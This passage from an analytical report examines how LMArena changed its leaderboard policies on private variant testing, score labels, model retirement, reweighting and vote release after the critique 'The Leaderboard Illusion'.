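Singh and colleagues also gave the three versions MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The scores were 66.5% without LMArena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. They conclude that the gains are "highly specific" to LMArena. The scores are weak evidence for that, because a model can become much more helpful in conversation without learning new facts. MMLU scores would probably stay flat whether training had produced a better chatbot or only one better suited to LMArena's voters. A stronger test would have people who don't use LMArena compare the three versions on their own questions.

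The best evidence in "The Leaderboard Illusion" that companies could tune their models for LMArena is that users' prompts repeat. The paper analyzed 197,217 single-prompt conversations that LMArena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting close paraphrases. A company with one month's prompts therefore already has a small part of what its models will be tested on the next month.

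However, more than nine in ten prompts did not recur, and there are no set answers to memorise because a new voter judges each pair of answers. Old prompts are probably more useful for learning what LMArena's users tend to ask and which answers they like. Neither side has measured how much of a winning variant's lead comes from tuning to those habits and preferences.

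## What LMArena changed, measured against the five recommendations

LMArena made three promises in its response to the critics. It would state in its policy that every provider may test several variants before release, as far as capacity allows. It would clearly mark models retired from battles. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release.

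Singh and colleagues had asked for much more. They wanted LMArena to publish the score of every tested variant, limit how many variants a provider may test, and retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models. They also wanted it to select battles to reduce statistical uncertainty and to disclose which models it had removed.

Nobody appears to have published a point-by-point check of what LMArena did about these five recommendations, so the verdicts below come from comparing the recommendations with LMArena's changelog and three versions of its policy. The first version dates from mid-2025. The second, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, is dated April 30, 2026. The third is undated and was on Arena's site in October 2026. Most of the changes came between the first two.

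| Rule | Mid-2025 | April 30, 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing several private variants | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score that rests on pre-release votes | No special label | "Preliminary" | "Preliminary" |
| How long a listed model must stay available | Two weeks | 30 days | 30 days |
| Votes released to the public | All leaderboard votes, from July 1, 2025 | "A fraction of the data" | "A fraction of the data" |
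| Data a provider gets from a private test | Up to 20% of the votes | Conversation data, no limit given | Conversation data, no limit given |

### Publishing every score

Singh and colleagues wanted the scores of all submitted models, including private variants, to be permanently public. They also wanted providers to disclose how many variants they had tested for past and new launches. LMArena adopted neither proposal. In October 2026 it still gave private test results only to the provider, who could withdraw the model at any time.

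LMArena is stricter with public models. Since at least April 2026, providers have been unable to stop a public model's test once it begins, and LMArena publishes the score whatever the result. The critics asked for this, but it covers only models that companies have already committed to releasing.

For private tests, LMArena chose a label instead. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on September 18, 2025, LMArena began marking a score "preliminary" whenever a provider had tested the model anonymously before releasing it. This is broader than the original promise, which applied only when a provider tested more than ten variants. "The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon in early 2025, so the promised label would have covered Meta but not Google or Amazon.

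The new label is also less informative because it doesn't show how many variants the provider tested, whereas the promised label would have shown that there were more than ten. LMArena also replaced the threshold of 2,000 new votes with "enough fresh votes".

The missing number matters because LMArena now lists models after as few as 1,000 votes, half its earlier figure, though it says it typically waits for more. At 1,000 votes, the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points too high by luck. If LMArena removed the label after another 1,000 votes, about 8 of those points would remain.

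LMArena could remove this luck entirely by leaving pre-release votes out of the public score. It has done something similar at least once. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards, using only votes cast since July 1. LMArena gave no reason in the changelog, but the entry shows that it can discard earlier votes. Doing this for all privately tested models would delay their rankings.

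Readers also still can't see how many variants are behind a score. Yang and Chen noted in September 2026 that neither this number nor the similarity of the variants is public. As a workaround, they propose calculating how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stops being convincing. In their example, a lead stays convincing with up to 17 hidden variants if the scores of each pair of variants have a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27. A reader can't tell which case applies without knowing how many the provider tested. The closest LMArena has come to disclosing this is its second-anniversary post, *Celebrating Community Impact*, which reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models but didn't break down the tests by provider.

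### Limiting private variants

LMArena did not cap the number of variants a provider can test. It kept its first promise by adding to the mid-2025 policy that providers "are all allowed to test multiple variants". This addressed the complaint that smaller companies didn't know they could ask to test several. The only limit is "our system's constraints", which LMArena does not quantify.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes its cap on variants in two ways, which would have different effects. Its summary suggests at most three variants at once. A company could still test 27 variants under that rule, in nine rounds of three. It would take up fewer battles at any one time but have just as many chances at a high score. The paper's longer discussion proposes a cap for each model launch, which would also limit the number of chances. That cap would apply to the provider as a whole, not to each type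 or size of model, because outsiders can't check which model a company is running on its own servers.

The 2026 policies do loosely limit total private testing. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Private variants can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles, one per battle, or up to 40% of all model appearances. All providers share this allowance, and the policy doesn't stop one company from using most of it.

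### Retiring models evenly

Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the bottom 30% of models in each licence group once the rankings had settled. None of the three policies contains a rule about licences, and LMArena's retirement criteria have become harder to check.

When Singh and colleagues wrote their critique, LMArena's rule for retiring models set numerical thresholds. LMArena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered better models at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that LMArena had not defined a series, that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough, and that prices change and differ between hosts. In 2026 LMArena reserved the right to retire models and gave examples of when it might, such as when a model is no longer available, a newer version exists,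 or "multiple model providers" offer something cheaper and better. Since these are only examples, LMArena could retire almost any model without breaking its policy.

The critics propose retiring the bottom 30% of each group but do not discuss a drawback. If proprietary models are stronger on average, this would remove some that beat many of the remaining open models, and voters would see more weak answers. The imbalance was also modest, with 80% of proprietary models retired compared with 88% to 89% of open ones. Regularly publishing a count of retirements by licence would be a less disruptive remedy, because anyone could then see whether the gap was growing.

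LMArena has not published such a count. Arena reported in the first half of 2026, in a post releasing its past leaderboards, that more than half of the models on its text leaderboard had some form of open licence. But a model can stay on the leaderboard long after it has stopped appearing in battles, so this figure can't substitute for the count.

The changelog addresses part of the critics' worry about retired models. In August 2025 LMArena explained that battles against models no longer on the leaderboard still count towards the remaining models' scores, which helps keep the network of comparisons connected.

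### Sampling and reweighting

"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that LMArena adopt the rule its own founders had proposed, which gives more battles to pairs of models whose results are still uncertain, and report regularly on its use. LMArena's April 2026 policy instead made a public model's chance of appearing "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience, such as extra battles for new or leading models. By October, LMArena had kept the adjustments but removed that example, so readers now learn less about which models get more battles.

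The two approaches overlap for new models, which have few votes and would get extra battles under either. In an introduction for users, LMArena says it shows new models more often "to collect meaningful data faster for everyone". The approaches differ for leading models that already have plenty of votes. LMArena favours these models so that users see better answers. There is also a statistical argument for favouring them, since readers care most about the order at the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), a study of how removing a few votes can change the leading models' ranks, describes a proposal to give top-ranked models more evaluation for this reason.

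On July 23, 2025, LMArena introduced an improved reweighting method. If one pair of models has 10,000 votes and another has 100, each vote on the second pair gets 100 times the weight of a vote on the first, so the two pairs count equally.

Reweighting is necessary because the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe every pair's win rate exactly. If it did, any mix of opponents would lead to the same scores in the long run. Instead, each score is a compromise between match-ups, and without reweighting the most common ones would dominate it. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, measured one such misfit in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predicted. They attribute this to voters comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for the misfit barely changed the order of the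 leaderboard, which suggests that the Bradley-Terry model is good enough for ranking but less reliable for predicting how often a new version will beat the old one.

Reweighting makes the scores less precise. In the example above, the 100 votes on the rare pair count for half the result. The average of the two win rates is therefore about as precise as it would be with 400 votes split evenly between the pairs, even though LMArena has 10,100. LMArena acknowledged that the new method would widen its margins of error and produce more ties.

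LMArena goes too far in its policy when it states that scores "remain unbiased" regardless of how it sets the sampling probabilities. Reweighting works only for pairs of models that still have some chance of being matched. A retired model is no longer matched with any other, so reweighting its votes from 2024 can't show how it would perform on prompts from 2026.

LMArena's publications show how much those prompts, and the site itself, can change. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a new interface, launched on May 27, 2025, that lets users continue a conversation after voting and then vote on a new pair of models. If the previous vote had a winner, both new models receive the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered the scores of all Gemini models, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick rose markedly. Models that LMArena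 retired before the change have no votes from these rounds.

In May 2026, LMArena also began counting votes from ordinary chats with a single model. It had been turning 10% of these sessions into battles since March. The prompts in these sessions were longer, harder and more often about coding. LMArena found two new biases in the votes: users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when their own company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. LMArena estimated both effects and corrected the scores for them. Correcting scores this way works better than reweighting when the source of a bias is known and there are enough votes to measure it. LMArena did not mention correcting for the different mix of prompts.

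Reweighting also cannot undo unequal access to data. A company that has received four times as many prompts as its rival can still train on all of them, even if each of its votes counts for a quarter as much. The later policies are looser on this point because they no longer mention the 20% limit on votes shared after a private test.

LMArena also now sells information about models' performance. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its paid evaluation service gives AI companies and other businesses detailed analysis based on its users' activity. LMArena launched the service in September 2025, and by June 2026 the service's annualized revenue was $100 million. LMArena does not explain in its policy how the service relates to pre-release testing, so a small provider can't tell from the policy how much more a paying customer learns.

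### Listing retired models and releasing votes

Of all the critics' proposals, LMArena came closest to meeting the one on disclosing retired models. In its mid-2025 policy, it promised to record models retired from battles in a public list as of June 15, 2025. The October 2026 policy still refers to the list, and the changelog directs readers to GitHub for updates. LMArena doesn't commit to a deadline for adding a model to the list, and nobody appears to have compared the list with the models that appear in battles.

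The list and the sampling rule should together prevent silent deprecation. If public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, a model whose sampling rate has fallen to nearly zero should be on the list. To make this easy to check, Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to count rarely sampled models as deprecated and to publish regularly, perhaps every quarter, how often each model faced each opponent. LMArena has committed to neither in its policies. Without those figures, outsiders would have to collect battles for months to check sampling rates, as the critics did.

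Beyond its initial three promises, LMArena also promised that from July 1, 2025, it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard, including the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce the rankings. That summer it released 140,000 text conversations with their votes, collected between April 17 and July 25. The release was useful, but it was probably only part of what LMArena had collected. It works out to about 1,400 votes a day, while the whole site had averaged roughly 4,000 a day in its first two years.

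LMArena had promised to release all the votes, but by April 2026 it promised only "a fraction of the data". It still wrote that anyone could audit the leaderboard with public data. An outsider can run the published code on the published votes, but can't reproduce the current scores without the unpublished ones. The history of past leaderboards that LMArena released in 2026 doesn't make this possible, because it contains scores and not individual votes. The later policies also omit an earlier statement that LMArena might release votes on models that never reached the leaderboard, with the names removed.

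### Rules prompted by Llama 4

LMArena made some of its firmest changes on a matter outside the five recommendations. In the statement Willison preserved, it had promised to update its policies after the Llama 4 episode. Under the 2026 rules, a provider can have a model's score listed up to two weeks before general release if users can already chat with the model on LMArena. The provider must publicly commit to the release, confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available for at least 30 days. If the provider breaks any of these conditions, LMArena removes the model until LMArena can retest it.

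Meta could not truthfully have given that confirmation for its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Enforcement still depends on somebody noticing a difference. Users could catch Meta's substitution because they could download the released model. A small change to a model that runs only on its provider's servers would be much harder to detect, and LMArena describes no test for it.

The April 2026 policy also let providers of public models choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. These instructions can change the style of a model's answers without changing the model. By October, LMArena had removed the sentence allowing this, but it did not state that it had ended the practice.

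### Outside assessments

Singh and colleagues presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. The paper's acceptance supports the quality of their audit, which covers data up to April 2025, but it isn't evidence about the later reforms.

The five recommendations do not address dishonest voting, which other researchers have studied. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* cites earlier work in which a few hundred manipulated votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. Singh and colleagues did not investigate such manipulation, but warned that LMArena might make it easier by telling providers when a test begins and which code name their model has. In September 2025 LMArena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. Such a filter should catch random voters more easily than a careful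 group that votes normally except when its own company's model appears.

There is little evidence on whether the changes have affected trust. For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, mostly doctoral students. Nearly all distrusted leaderboard rankings but used them as a rough guide, and they preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The sample is too small and too concentrated in one university to represent researchers in general, and the study did not compare opinions before and after LMArena's reforms.
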